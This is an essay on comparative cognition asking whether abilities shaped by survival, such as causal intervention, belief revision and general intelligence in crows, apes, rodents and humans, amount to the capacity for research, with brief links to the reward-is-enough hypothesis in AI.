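The box was transparent and had six holes. In observation trials, the block lay on a ledge inside with a piece of meat attached. A crow that pulled at this meat knocked the block onto a platform, which turned and released a second piece. In experimental trials, the block lay outside on the ground, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the hole above the platform. It had never done this before, but it had seen the falling block release meat.

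Five wild-caught crows each had 100 trials of each kind. They got the meat every time the block was on the ledge and never when it was on the ground. The researchers trained three other crows to lift and drop the block by moving it away from the ledge in small steps and rewarding success at each step. This took 112 trials on average and shows that crows can make the movements.

With a marble in place of the meat, 16 of 22 two-year-old children solved the problem. One did so before seeing the block fall, and the other 15 needed about six trials on average. Nine of the 14 successful children whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail put the block straight into the correct hole. By chance, only two or three would have done so.

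The comparison was not entirely even. Each child sat on a carer's lap while an adult encouraged them to get the ball, and two-year-olds have probably put many things through holes before. The team also excluded 15 other children, nearly all because the apparatus jammed or because they put their hands into the holes. Only five crows were tested, so even if 45% of New Caledonian crows could solve the problem, there would be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) that all five would fail. The result is good evidence that crows are worse at this than small children, but weak evidence that no crow can do it.

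Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015), in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, called the conclusion premature. They objected to the study's method, its theory and its treatment of earlier work. That work included an experiment by von Bayern in which crows learned to collapse a platform with their beaks to get food. When a tube put the platform out of reach, two of the four crows dropped stones onto it without any training. Taylor's team had already argued that this didn't count as a causal intervention, which requires learning from observation, because these birds had felt the platform give way under their own beaks.

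Both sides may be right about their own birds. Von Bayern's crows were inventive in finding a new way to produce an effect, but they didn't discover the effect, because they already knew how to produce it. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* reports another case of inventiveness, in which four of eight crows joined short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food, and one built tools of three and four pieces. The paper says direct reinforcement could not account for this, but it calls the underlying mental processes opaque.

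Wild New Caledonian crows make tools and rely on them to survive. If Taylor's five birds really couldn't intervene on a cause they had only watched, an animal can survive and use tools well without that ability. That would refute the universal reading for research, so the small sample matters less than whether those birds really lacked the ability. None of the experiments tested whether the crows, rats or children could intervene to tell two possible causes apart, which is the use of interventions that matters most for research.

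### Causes that nobody can see

In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli claimed that only humans reason about relations that they can't observe. A crow can see a block land on a platform and the platform turn, but it can't see the weight that makes the platform turn. If the claim is right, the crow never thinks about hidden causes like this, and it couldn't think of a fungus as the reason that acorns rot. The claim would therefore rule out much of research for every other species, however well it survives.

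One objection is that New Caledonian crows seem to infer hidden agents. In the experiments Taylor and colleagues cite as evidence, eight crows learned to use a tool to get food from a box, which the researchers then put next to a hide. The crows had to infer what was making a lifeless object move, as an animal in a forest might infer from a shaking branch that something is in the tree. Critics proposed that association or distraction could explain the crows' behaviour, but the researchers disputed this.

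Even if the crows did infer an agent, they could see such agents on other occasions. Weight is never visible, and no one could see the fungus without a microscope. Taylor (2020) accepts this difference in a review written twenty years after Povinelli's book *Folk Physics for Apes*, and describes growing evidence that New Caledonian crows do not reason about unobservable causal mechanisms.

Results from a water puzzle partly support both sides. An animal can drop stones into a tube of water to raise the food floating on it. New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays do better than children up to the age of seven at some versions of this task, such as choosing objects that sink over objects that float. In another version, a stone dropped into one tube raises the water in a second tube that appears unconnected. Children succeed at this, but the jays fail. The action and its reward are the same as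 before, so jays that learned from reward alone should have found it just as easy. They must have been relying partly on how the water looked, which suggests some grasp of the visible mechanism. But Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli would also expect this result, since the jays failed when the connection was hidden.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that causal understanding is not a single general ability, because the birds do better than seven-year-old children at one task and worse than two-year-olds at another. This counts against the transfer premise, because if animals have several separate kinds of causal understanding, an animal's skill at the kind that brings food is a poor guide to its skill at the others.

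The best evidence against Penn and his co-authors may come from apes judging what others can see. Melis and Monsó describe an experiment in which chimpanzees could steal food from either of two containers. The lids looked identical, but the chimpanzees had learned from experience that they could see through only one of them. When a human competitor was there, they preferred to steal from the container with the opaque lid. Because the lids looked the same, the chimpanzees had to use what they knew of their own view to judge what the human could see. Whether a person can see a hand approaching is the kind of relation that only humans are supposed to reason about. A sceptic could answer that the chimpanzees had merely linked one lid with being hidden. Even if chimpanzees can judge what rivals see, that ability might not help with reasoning about weight or fungi.

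### Changing one's mind

The evidence that chimpanzees can revise a belief is stronger. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, in which researchers hid food in boxes and gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where it was. Strong evidence was seeing the food in a box or seeing a human put it there, and weak evidence was a rattle or a few crumbs.

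A rational chooser should combine the evidence whatever order it comes in. If two boxes are equally likely at first and the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{box A})}{P(\text{box B})} = \frac{\text{strength of the evidence for A}}{\text{strength of the evidence for B}}$$

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the apple is in that box than if it is in the other. Suppose that seeing the apple has a strength of 20 and hearing a rattle has a strength of 3. A chimpanzee that sees an apple in A and then hears a rattle in B should stay with A, because the odds are 20 to 3. If it hears the rattle in A first and then sees an apple in B, the odds are 3 to 20 and it should switch. An animal that always followed the latest evidence would switch both times, and a stubborn one would never switch.

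The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represent pieces of evidence explicitly and weigh them against each other. In the simplest case, though, a preference for sight over hearing, which could be inborn, would produce the same choices.

Melis and Monsó describe a gazelle that believes it is safe to drink at a waterhole, then hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. The gazelle responds to evidence without needing to think about evidence, which they call *unreflective* responsiveness. Some philosophers accept that animals can do this but hold that only humans respond to reasons *as reasons*, which means recognising something as evidence and assessing how good it is.

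To test for this, Melis and Monsó look for responses to evidence that undermines other evidence. Suppose the rattle in box A turns out to have come from a loose screw. This reduces the rattle's strength as evidence from 3 to 1, so the odds return to even, but it is no sign that the apple is in B. Seeing an apple in B would instead *override* the rattle by adding evidence for B. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal can respond properly to undermining evidence only by thinking about how reliable the first evidence was.

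Melis and Monsó describe a study in which a person pointed dogs first to a container with food in it, then sometimes to an empty one, and then correctly again. By the last stage, the dogs tended not to follow that person's pointing, but they did follow a newcomer's. In another study, chimpanzees chose between a large grape behind a lens that shrank it and a small grape behind a lens that magnified it. All of them learned to take the one that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó doubt that the chimpanzees had just learned a simple rule to choose the grape that looked smaller, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such rules.

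Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, sympathise with the idea but reject the evidence. The dogs learned that the person was unreliable by repeatedly going to an empty container. Each failure was overriding evidence, and enough of them could have broken the association between that person's pointing and food. The dogs had no such failures with the newcomer. Likewise, the chimpanzees could have learned to avoid whichever grape looked bigger once it was in its box, because doing so kept getting them the grape that was actually bigger. Niederl and Virányi call this the *Acquisition Problem*. If an animal discovers that a source is unreliable through its own failures with that source, its later caution can't show whether it assessed the source or just learned from the failures. They conclude only that the evidence gives no reason to prefer either explanation,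 not that the simpler one is true. They make essentially the same objection about Schleihauf's chimpanzees, arguing that the new evidence overrode the old instead of undermining it.

Which explanation is right matters a lot for research, because the forester with the faulty rod has to doubt every measurement she made with it, including those that nothing has contradicted. A dog that has stopped following one person's pointing may have no doubts about that person's other signals. Vervet monkeys have come closer to showing this wider kind of doubt. Researchers repeatedly played them one monkey's call for "another group is nearby" when there was no other group. The listeners came to pay little attention to that call, and less attention to the same monkey's call for a fight with another group. But they did not ignore the second call altogether, and since the two calls have similar meanings, the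 monkeys could simply have become bored with both.

Niederl and Virányi propose a cleaner test. An animal learns separately that food lies at the end of two tunnels, that one tunnel is opaque, and that a certain human competes for food. Then, for the first time, it has to choose a tunnel while the competitor watches. The opaque tunnel is a better choice only because of the competitor, and the animal has had no chance to learn this from failure. The experiment with the lids looks closer to this design than the studies they criticise do, if the chimpanzees had not already practised stealing from that person.

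### Questions that nobody set

In all of these experiments, a human chose the problem and usually made food depend on the answer. Animals came closest to raising a question themselves in another study that Melis and Monsó describe. Apes chose between two boxes after looking through a window in each, and then saw the contents through a second window, sometimes with a lens that made the two views disagree. Before making a final choice, they could look in from above, and they did so significantly more often when the views had conflicted. The apes noticed that they didn't know enough and looked again. A lot of research begins that way, but the apes needed the information to get the better reward.

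A test of curiosity for its own sake would have to remove that motive. For example, a box that has always given a crow meat could start giving the same amount after a delay or from a different side. If the crow kept examining the box and tried things to see what caused the change, it would have found its own question. If it just ate the meat, it might lack curiosity, or it might have more urgent needs. Emily Sanford, one of the researchers on the chimpanzee study, said in SciTechDaily that animals "may not know what science is," but that they deal with complex environments intelligently.

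The evidence also comes from different species. Chimpanzees weigh evidence about apples and some crows invent tools, but nobody has shown one animal exploring, intervening, inferring a hidden cause and revising its view in a single investigation. Selection for survival has produced something like several parts of research, which gives the small-change reading some support. That support is limited because researchers don't know how much it takes to combine the parts and direct them at something other than food.

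| Part of research | Found | Disputed | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring without immediate reward | Rats learn links between signals before food is involved; great apes check before choosing | Nothing in these studies | Sustained investigation that never leads to food, in any animal |
| Intervening to learn a cause | Two-year-old children reproduce a cause they have watched | Whether rats distinguish seeing from doing; whether New Caledonian crows create causal interventions | Separating two possible causes by producing each in turn, in any animal |
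| Reasoning about hidden causes | Humans | Hidden agents in New Caledonian crows; what others can see in great apes | Hidden mechanisms such as weight, in New Caledonian crows |
| Revising a belief when its grounds fail | Chimpanzees switch for stronger evidence and not for weaker | Whether chimpanzees, dogs and vervet monkeys assess evidence as evidence | Distrust of a source in an entirely new setting, without earlier failures to learn from |
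| Pursuing a question nobody set | Humans | Whether apes that seek more information when evidence conflicts come close | Any other animal |

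## Is intelligence in animals general, and can tests tell?

The chimpanzees that weighed evidence and the crows that dropped stones were all trying to get food. The transfer premise is that such abilities can be applied to any other subject. This is more plausible if an animal uses one general ability to find nuts, avoid hawks and do everything else than if it has a separate skill for each. Psychologists look for a general ability by giving many individuals several different problems and checking whether the same individuals do well on all of them.

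### A common factor in test scores

The method comes from research on people. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others, and proposed a hidden factor, *g*, to account for the variation the tests share.

Suppose that five jays take three tests, each scored out of 10:

| Jay | Remembering a hiding place | Opening a new box | Learning that a rule has been reversed |
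|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). Here it is 0.7 for every pair of tests. Researchers then look for the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* describes how this works for mice. Each animal ends up with a score much like its average across the tests, except that tests more closely tied to the common factor have more weight. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the correlation *r*, the factor's share of the variation is

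$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

For the jays this is (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 80%. If the three tests had nothing to do with one another, it would still be 33%, because any weighted sum captures some variation. (When the correlations differ and *r* is their average, the formula gives a minimum.)

This result is due entirely to jays D and E. Among A, B and C, a bird that does well on one test tends to do badly on another, and every correlation is −0.5. The factor therefore depends on which birds are in the sample. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the same point about *g* in people, which is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any one person's abilities are. If every jay scored 10 on every test, they would all be good at everything, but there would be no *g* because their scores wouldn't vary.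 Halving every score in the table would leave the correlations unchanged, so *g* doesn't measure how able the birds are either.

Nor does a common factor have to come from one mechanism. D and E might be better at reasoning, or they might just be hungrier than the others or less afraid of the apparatus. It is even possible that nothing is common to all three tests. Suppose that attention, eyesight and persistence are unrelated and equally important, and that:

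- remembering a hiding place takes attention and eyesight;
- opening a box takes eyesight and persistence;
- learning a reversal takes persistence and attention.

Suppose three tests each depend equally on two independent ingredients, and each pair of tests shares one of them. Each correlation is then 0.5, and the "general" factor accounts for 67% of the variation, even though no ingredient matters in all three tests. Arden and Zietsch (2017), *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, makes this objection. Abilities could also start out separate and become correlated without a common cause, because they help one another develop as the animal grows up.

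These explanations have different consequences for the transfer premise. If D and E are better at reasoning, they might also reason better about problems unrelated to food, whereas better eyesight would not help them do that.

### How general are animals?

The best evidence comes from rodents. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed tests of mice and rats and found that *g* generally accounts for 30 to 40% of the variation, about the same as in people. Most of the tests were basic, such as learning to tell smells apart, finding the way through a maze or avoiding something unpleasant. In one study, though, mice with higher *g* searched a complex maze more efficiently and were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out familiar ones.

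In mice, *g* is probably not just a lack of fear, even though a frightened mouse will probably do badly on every test. One team took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including how well they ran, swam and balanced. Mice with higher *g* explored more, but *g* was unrelated to their general activity, their physical characteristics and direct measures of fear. In a later experiment, drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without improving their test scores.

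The evidence from primates is more mixed. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a battery of tests to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. According to Burkart and colleagues, they found a general factor (*g*). Another team found one in 99 chimpanzees, and the results were stable when the team retested 86 of them two years later. But the chimpanzee finding depends on the statistical method. The data seemed to contain no *g* after a common procedure that redraws the factors so that each test belongs mainly to one of them.

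Two studies that pooled individuals from several species found no general factor (*g*). One covered 23 great apes and the other, *A Modular Mind?* (2012), seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual scores may have hidden *g*, or that these species were too similar in general ability. That may be right, but almost any negative result from a small sample could be explained this way. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that these studies can't show whether *g* is absent or the samples were too small to detect it.

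In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests, rather than extracting factors. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. At that average, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

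This seems to contradict the 30 to 40% in the rodent review, but the formula for the jays shows that both can be true:

| Number of tests | Factor's share if the tests are unrelated | Factor's share if the average correlation is 0.185 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% |
| 8 | 13% | 29% |
| 20 | 5% | 23% |

With five to eight tests, correlations that Poirier and colleagues consider weak are enough to produce a factor that explains about 30% of the variance. That percentage looks large mainly because test batteries for animals are short. The confidence interval excludes zero, so a general factor probably explains some of how animals differ, but not much.

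The percentage of variation in test scores that a single factor accounts for is also a poor guide to which species is more intelligent. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, re-analysed results from three learning tests that another team had given to two groups of about 29 and 21 bees. A single factor accounted for 46.8% and 52.3% of the variation, compared with 45.9% in a large analysis of human data. They also cite a figure of 57% for guppies. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of birds in the crow family, one component accounted for 93.4% of the variation across five tests. The statistical methods differ, but even if they were the same, it would not be sensible to conclude from these percentages that guppies have more general minds than people.

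Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues take the bees as possible evidence that general ability exists in every animal with an organised nervous system, though they stress that others must replicate the result. Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary reported their tests of cleaner fish in *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*, but a re-analysis of the four tests reported a general factor of 19%.

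*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) has since reported a common factor in pigeons, which researchers often give the same tasks as primates. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also found one in dogs, but describes it as only a statistical construct until other evidence shows what it measures. It might measure how fast an animal forms associations. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on associative learning in these tests than people do, and that people may be more likely to work out a rule. If so, *g* could be a different ability in pigeons than in people, even if it looks similar statistically.

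There is some evidence that animals that do well on cognitive tests also do better in the wild. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports such a link. Results for bowerbirds conflict, since birds with higher *g* mated more successfully in a study of 21 birds but not in a study of 11. Even a reliable link would not show that the animals have a general ability, because a mouse that remembers well where its burrow is may live longer whether or not that memory is part of one.

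### Correlation is not transfer

A high *g* would not establish the transfer premise, because a correlation between tests means only that individuals who do well on one tend to do well on another. They may still have had to learn each task from scratch.

Testing for transfer requires training animals on one task and checking whether they improve on others. Burkart and colleagues' review describes two such experiments with mice. The first, a study of 29 mice, tested extensive training in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The training improved *g*, largely because the mice became better at focusing on what was relevant, and the improvement was smaller when the training demanded less attention. In the second, a study of 69 mice, young mice exposed to 12 unfamiliar environments explored more afterwards, but their *g* was no higher than that of mice without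 this experience.

So practising in one maze can help a mouse in a different test. This supports a modest transfer premise, and it is better evidence than correlations. However, the skill that transferred was mostly attention, and it transferred to other learning tests in the same laboratory. Attention is useful in research too, but it doesn't produce hypotheses, such as the idea that a fungus might be rotting the acorns.

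### Separate skills for separate problems

The main alternative to a general ability is a collection of specialised skills. Some psychologists, including Sara Shettleworth, who proposed the simple rule for hoarding jays, assume that animals have specialised skills unless evidence for general intelligence shows otherwise. For example, a bird that stores food may remember very well where its stores are and have no special talent for remembering anything else. Burkart and colleagues explain why evolution might favour such skills. If the same problem recurs predictably over many generations, an inherited solution is quick and reliable, whereas learning is slow and uses a lot of brain tissue. A general ability should be worth more in an unpredictable environment.

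This is awkward for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, at least as a claim about evolution. Silver and colleagues expect agents to acquire the abilities that their environment repeatedly demands. But a demand that recurs in the same form favours a specialised skill, which is the kind least likely to transfer. The examples that best support the demand premise may therefore do little to support the transfer premise. Defenders would do better to emphasise worlds that keep changing, like the invented forest with many novel seasons.

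Burkart and colleagues doubt that evolution always favours specialised skills. They note that direct evidence for separate neural units, each with its own adaptive function, is rare even in invertebrates, and that brains seem to acquire new functions mostly by reusing existing tissue. They add that a learned skill can look inborn. Someone who has solved hundreds of equations can do it quickly and without effort, although nobody is born knowing algebra. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't.

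A squirrel's quickness with nuts could be inherited or learned. One way to find out is to compare squirrels from similar populations that grew up with different foods. The skill should be much the same in all of them if it is inherited, but should vary with what each population had to learn if it is learned. Burkart and colleagues conclude that animal minds are a mixture of inherited and learned skills, in proportions that differ among species. Evaluating the transfer premise therefore requires knowing both what an animal is good at and how it became good at it.

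### Do species differ at all?

The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, so a goldfish would be as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He argued that one species may do worse than another on a test because it is more fearful, has duller senses or cares less about the reward, and that an experimenter has to rule out all of these "contextual variables" before attributing the result to lower intelligence. If he is right, the very different demands of living in a pond and living in a forest have made no difference to intelligence, and there is little reason to expect a harder survival task to bring an agent closer to doing research.

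Comparisons among primates count against his view. In one analysis of 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of laboratory test, a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species' rankings, with the great apes ahead of all the others. Another analysis used reports of how often 62 primate species invented new behaviours, learned from one another, used tools, extracted hidden food and deceived rivals. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation among species. Burkart and colleagues report that the two rankings agreed with each other and with brain size.

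Fear of a laboratory apparatus can't explain how often an animal uses tools in a forest, so the agreement between the two analyses is hard to reconcile with Macphail's hypothesis. A defender could reply that apes have better hands, which would help them in both places, but better hands would not obviously help them deceive rivals. The hypothesis is harder to reject for distantly related vertebrates. A goldfish and a chimpanzee differ in too many contextual variables to match in one experiment. A researcher can vary one at a time, for instance by testing goldfish at several levels of hunger, but a critic can always name another variable that might explain the difference.

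### Apes and small children

If general ability explained the whole difference between people and apes, people should do better on every kind of problem. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two. Some tests were about the physical world and included following a hidden object as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Others were social and included learning from a demonstration, using a pointing gesture to find something and understanding what somebody intended. The chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tests, and both did better than the orangutans. The children did better than both ape species on the social tests.

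This suggests that two-year-olds have a particular advantage over chimpanzees in dealing with other people, from whom they will learn most of what they later know, rather than a general advantage in intelligence. A chimpanzee's skill with objects does not show that it can learn from others as well as a child does, although both abilities help it survive.

The social tests may, however, favour children. When a human demonstrates or points, only the child is dealing with its own species. Upbringing also matters. Matsui and Hata (2025), in *On the significance of biogenic approach in comparative cognition*, note that captive chimpanzees point at things to draw somebody's attention to them, while wild apes hardly ever do. Psychologists who had tested only wild apes might have concluded that apes can't point.

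When Herrmann's team re-analysed 15 of the tests in 2010, they found two separate factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children, and no *g* in either group. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people have no *g*, given the evidence from hundreds of other datasets. Burkart and colleagues attribute this to the tests, some of which had too little variation in scores. The same explanation could also apply to the chimpanzees, so their result is not good evidence that they lack a general ability.

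### What failing or passing can mean

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has complained that researchers often hold humans to a lower standard than animals, and the treatment of Herrmann's children would be an example. In another example, a man described by William James went upstairs to change for dinner and got into bed. Nobody infers that he can't plan, but researchers would probably treat a similar mistake by a jay as evidence that its foresight is limited.

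Animals often fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The magazine Asterisk describes how gibbons ignored useful tools that researchers had laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are good for swinging but bad for picking things up from a flat surface. When the tools hung from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed a test of self-recognition because the mirrors were too small. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of inability. The evidence is stronger if the animal has shown that it can make the required movements, as Taylor's trained crows did, and still fails after experimenters have changed the reward and the apparatus.

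Success can be just as misleading. In the 1970s, visitors to American arcades could play tic-tac-toe against a chicken that hardly ever lost. Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, explains that the chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed, and a computer then chose the move. Anyone who tested the chicken on a real board would have seen at once that it couldn't play.

Psychologists guard against such mistakes with Morgan's canon, a rule named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, they don't credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour. This is a sensible protection against enthusiasm, particularly since, as Asterisk remarks, journals and the public reward surprising abilities more than dull explanations. But applying the canon when the evidence is inconclusive doesn't show that the animal used the lower process. Lind's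 associative model of the ravens likewise left open whether they had planned. Halina also rejects the assumption behind much of this debate, that an animal is either intelligent or governed by instinct and association. She argues that inherited tendencies and associative learning often make flexible behaviour possible, and she recommends looking for signs of how an animal solves a problem as well as whether it succeeds.

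### The digger wasp

The best-known story about mindless success concerns the digger wasp, which puts its larva in a hole with some prey. Burkart and colleagues repeat a 1968 account by Wooldridge, in which a wasp interrupted while measuring the hole has to restart the whole sequence. They use this as an example of behaviour that looks reasoned but is inflexible. The story suits anyone who thinks survival requires no thought, because the wasp does a complicated job well and apparently can't adjust it. In 2013, however, the philosopher Fred Keijzer published a history of the story whose title describes it as an old and questionable anecdote that the cognitive sciences kept repeating.

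Even if the wasp always did start again, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose that measuring the hole takes one minute, that a hole of the wrong size wastes two hours of work, and that 5% of interruptions change the hole. Measuring again then saves six minutes on average (5% of 120) for one minute of work. A careful builder, or a wasp that could reason about its situation, would therefore measure again every time.

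To show that the wasp is following a fixed routine, an experimenter would have to make the repetition pointless, for example by interrupting many wasps repeatedly without disturbing the holes, and then count how many eventually skip the measurement. If some do, the routine isn't fixed, but if none do, the wasps may be unable to change it or may need more experience than the experimenter gave them. Even a clear result would apply only to nesting. A wasp could be rigid about its nest and flexible in finding its way home, just as a bird can have an exceptional memory only for stored food. Other insects have turned out to be less mechanical than people once thought, and Asterisk mentions bees that learn abstract rules about whether things are the same or different.

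The wasp is therefore a poor counterexample to the demand premise until somebody rules out these alternatives, and so is the squirrel. Squirrels very likely can't do research, but the evidence for this is that people have watched them for centuries and seen nothing close to it, not that squirrels have failed a good test.

### From animals to machines

If the claim is that learning to survive by reward always implies the ability to do research and plan ahead, it covers programs as well as animals, and a counterexample of either kind would refute it. A claim about what usually happens in animals is harder to extend to programs, because they don't share the ancestry or upbringing of the animals it is based on.

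Inferences from *g* are the least safe. Suppose a sixth jay scores 10 at remembering hiding places. The average score is 6 and the correlation is 0.7, so the best guess for its score at opening boxes is 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8. A program that stores every hiding place in a list would also score 10, but it may score 0 with the boxes, because the correlation was found in jays, not programs. Halina gives the real example of AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, which was far better than people at Go but could not play chess or even a non-standard version of Go. In a person, great skill at Go would at least suggest some ability to learn chess.

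The story of the chicken also applies well to trained programs. If a program finds food and avoids predators in a simulated forest, its designers should change the forest to see what that success depends on. They can do this more thoroughly than they could with a chicken, because they can copy the program and test each copy in a different world, or give it the tasks that psychologists give to animals.

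Asterisk reports that GPT-3, an early large language model, often failed mathematical word problems but solved them when users added the words "Let's think step by step". The model already had the ability, but the original question did not bring it out. A program that survives well but fails a test of planning may likewise need the problem in a different form, or it may be unable to plan. Its designers can't tell which from one failure.

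## Why can humans do science if survival never rewarded it?

Natural selection has produced at least one species that does research. Early humans lived by hunting and gathering, and proving theorems did not help them have more children, yet their descendants do mathematics and physics. This is the best evidence for inferring research ability from survival, but how well it supports that inference depends on why humans can do science. If foraging already required scientific reasoning, the human case supports the demand premise. If science grew out of abilities that had other uses, it supports the transfer premise. If science depends mostly on what people learn from earlier generations, an individual's success at surviving may have little to do with the ability to do research.

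### Wallace's problem

Alfred Russel Wallace, who co-discovered natural selection, did not believe that it could explain the human mind. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he argued that selection makes an animal only slightly better than its rivals, and so can't develop an organ far beyond its use. On a common scale of brain size, he put apes at 10, foraging peoples at 26 and Europeans at 32. But he thought that foragers needed hardly more intelligence than wolves that hunt in packs or foxes that bury surplus food. He claimed that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them, and inferred that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as a breeder improves cattle.

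Mathematics was one of his main examples. He mentioned tribes that counted only to three or five, and guessed that a good mathematician's ability exceeded theirs by more than a thousand to one, although their brains differed in size by no more than six to five. He couldn't see how selection could have favoured abstract ideas of number and form before anyone had a use for them.

Wallace's evidence was poor. He called foragers "savages" and claimed that their languages had no words for abstract ideas, which was prejudiced and wrong. He also compared people who had spent years studying mathematics with people who had never studied it, so the comparison measured schooling as much as ability. According to SciPer's *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, a reviewer at the time attacked his use of brain size by pointing out that elephants and whales have larger brains than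 Napoleon.

Even without the evidence from skulls, the problem remains, because people from any society can learn mathematics that none of their ancestors used. Wallace thought that selection never produces more than the environment demands, which is a strict version of the principle behind the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Anyone who rejects his claim that a higher intelligence guided human evolution can argue instead that foraging required some science, that selection can produce more than survival demands, or that the ability to do science lies partly outside the individual brain.

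### Tracking as early science

Louis Liebenberg, who has studied hunters in southern Africa, thinks foraging did require scientific reasoning, and he regards tracking as an early form of science. In a 2010 reply to Wallace, the psychologist Steven Pinker also argued that foragers had uses for such reasoning.

An invented hunt shows why this is plausible. A hunter loses an antelope's trail on hard ground and thinks it equally likely that the animal went to water or into the hills. There is a patch of soft ground on the way to the water. If the antelope went that way, she has an 80% chance of finding fresh prints there, and if it didn't, she has a 5% chance of mistaking old prints for fresh ones. She looks and finds nothing. The chance that it went to water is now

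$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

so she heads for the hills. She has formed a hypothesis about something she can't see, worked out what it predicts, chosen where to look and changed her mind. She may also eat that evening, whereas the forester has to wait until spring. Hunting could therefore reward this kind of reasoning often enough to meet Silver and colleagues' condition that the demand be repeated.

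Whether tracking requires hypotheses depends partly on the hunter's body. A wolf can follow an antelope by scent without any hypothesis. Even a human might manage with a simpler method, such as walking in widening circles until the prints reappear. To show that tracking requires hypotheses, somebody would need to compare hunters who predict where the animal went with hunters who only search, and find that the searchers catch much less.

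Tracking also differs from most of science. The hunter has seen many antelopes, so she knows what sort of thing made the prints. The forester has to think of a fungus she has never seen, and a mathematician studies objects that leave no physical traces. If Liebenberg is right, survival rewarded several parts of research in humans, including some that nobody has shown in other animals. But explaining how humans can do algebra still requires the transfer premise.

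### Abilities with unintended uses

Wallace's rule that selection gives an animal no more than it needs is the weakest part of his argument. An ability spreads because of its current uses, but nothing limits it to those uses. A hand that can chip a stone into a blade can also hold a pen. Wallace noticed that the human hand and voice had powers he thought foragers never used, and took this as further evidence of a guiding intelligence. He could have concluded instead that selection often produces more than survival requires.

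An early reply, *Man and Natural Selection*, made this point about animals, suggesting that people's success in taming and teaching them shows that animals, too, have more brain power than they habitually use. Later experiments support this, including ones in which pigeons sorted photographs and crows used stones as tools. If unused ability proved that a higher intelligence had planned ahead for humans, it would prove the same for these animals.

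Humans can learn skills that selection has had little chance to shape, such as reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, yet nearly any child can learn to. Children also learn to talk without lessons but need years of school to learn algebra. This is what one would expect if selection favoured speech and algebra is a by-product, although algebra might simply be harder.

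Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, holds a modern version of this view. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said that selection had shaped human brains for making handaxes and water-pouches and for outwitting other people, and that the same brains were general enough to build nuclear plants. He acknowledged that people also needed some new ways of thinking, but said these could spread much faster than genes because they required no change to the brain.

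This is the transfer premise applied to one species, and for humans it is almost certainly true in some form. It is a weak explanation, though, because anything can be called a by-product. A good account would identify which ancestral ability people use when they do mathematics, and use that to predict who finds mathematics easy and which mistakes people make. It would also explain why the crow's unused abilities don't extend to science. The human case shows that an animal selected for survival can transfer its abilities to new subjects, but not what an animal needs to do so.

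### Knowledge that outlives its discoverer

Humans may be able to do science because they build on what earlier generations learned, and Wallace's own evidence supports this explanation. He reported that a Stone Age skull from a Swiss lake dwelling matched that of a modern Swiss youth, and he quoted the biologist Thomas Huxley's remark that one very old skull might have belonged to a philosopher. If the brains were much the same and only the later people had physics, the difference probably came from what each had learned from earlier generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of the view that accumulated culture, more than individual cleverness, explains what humans can do.

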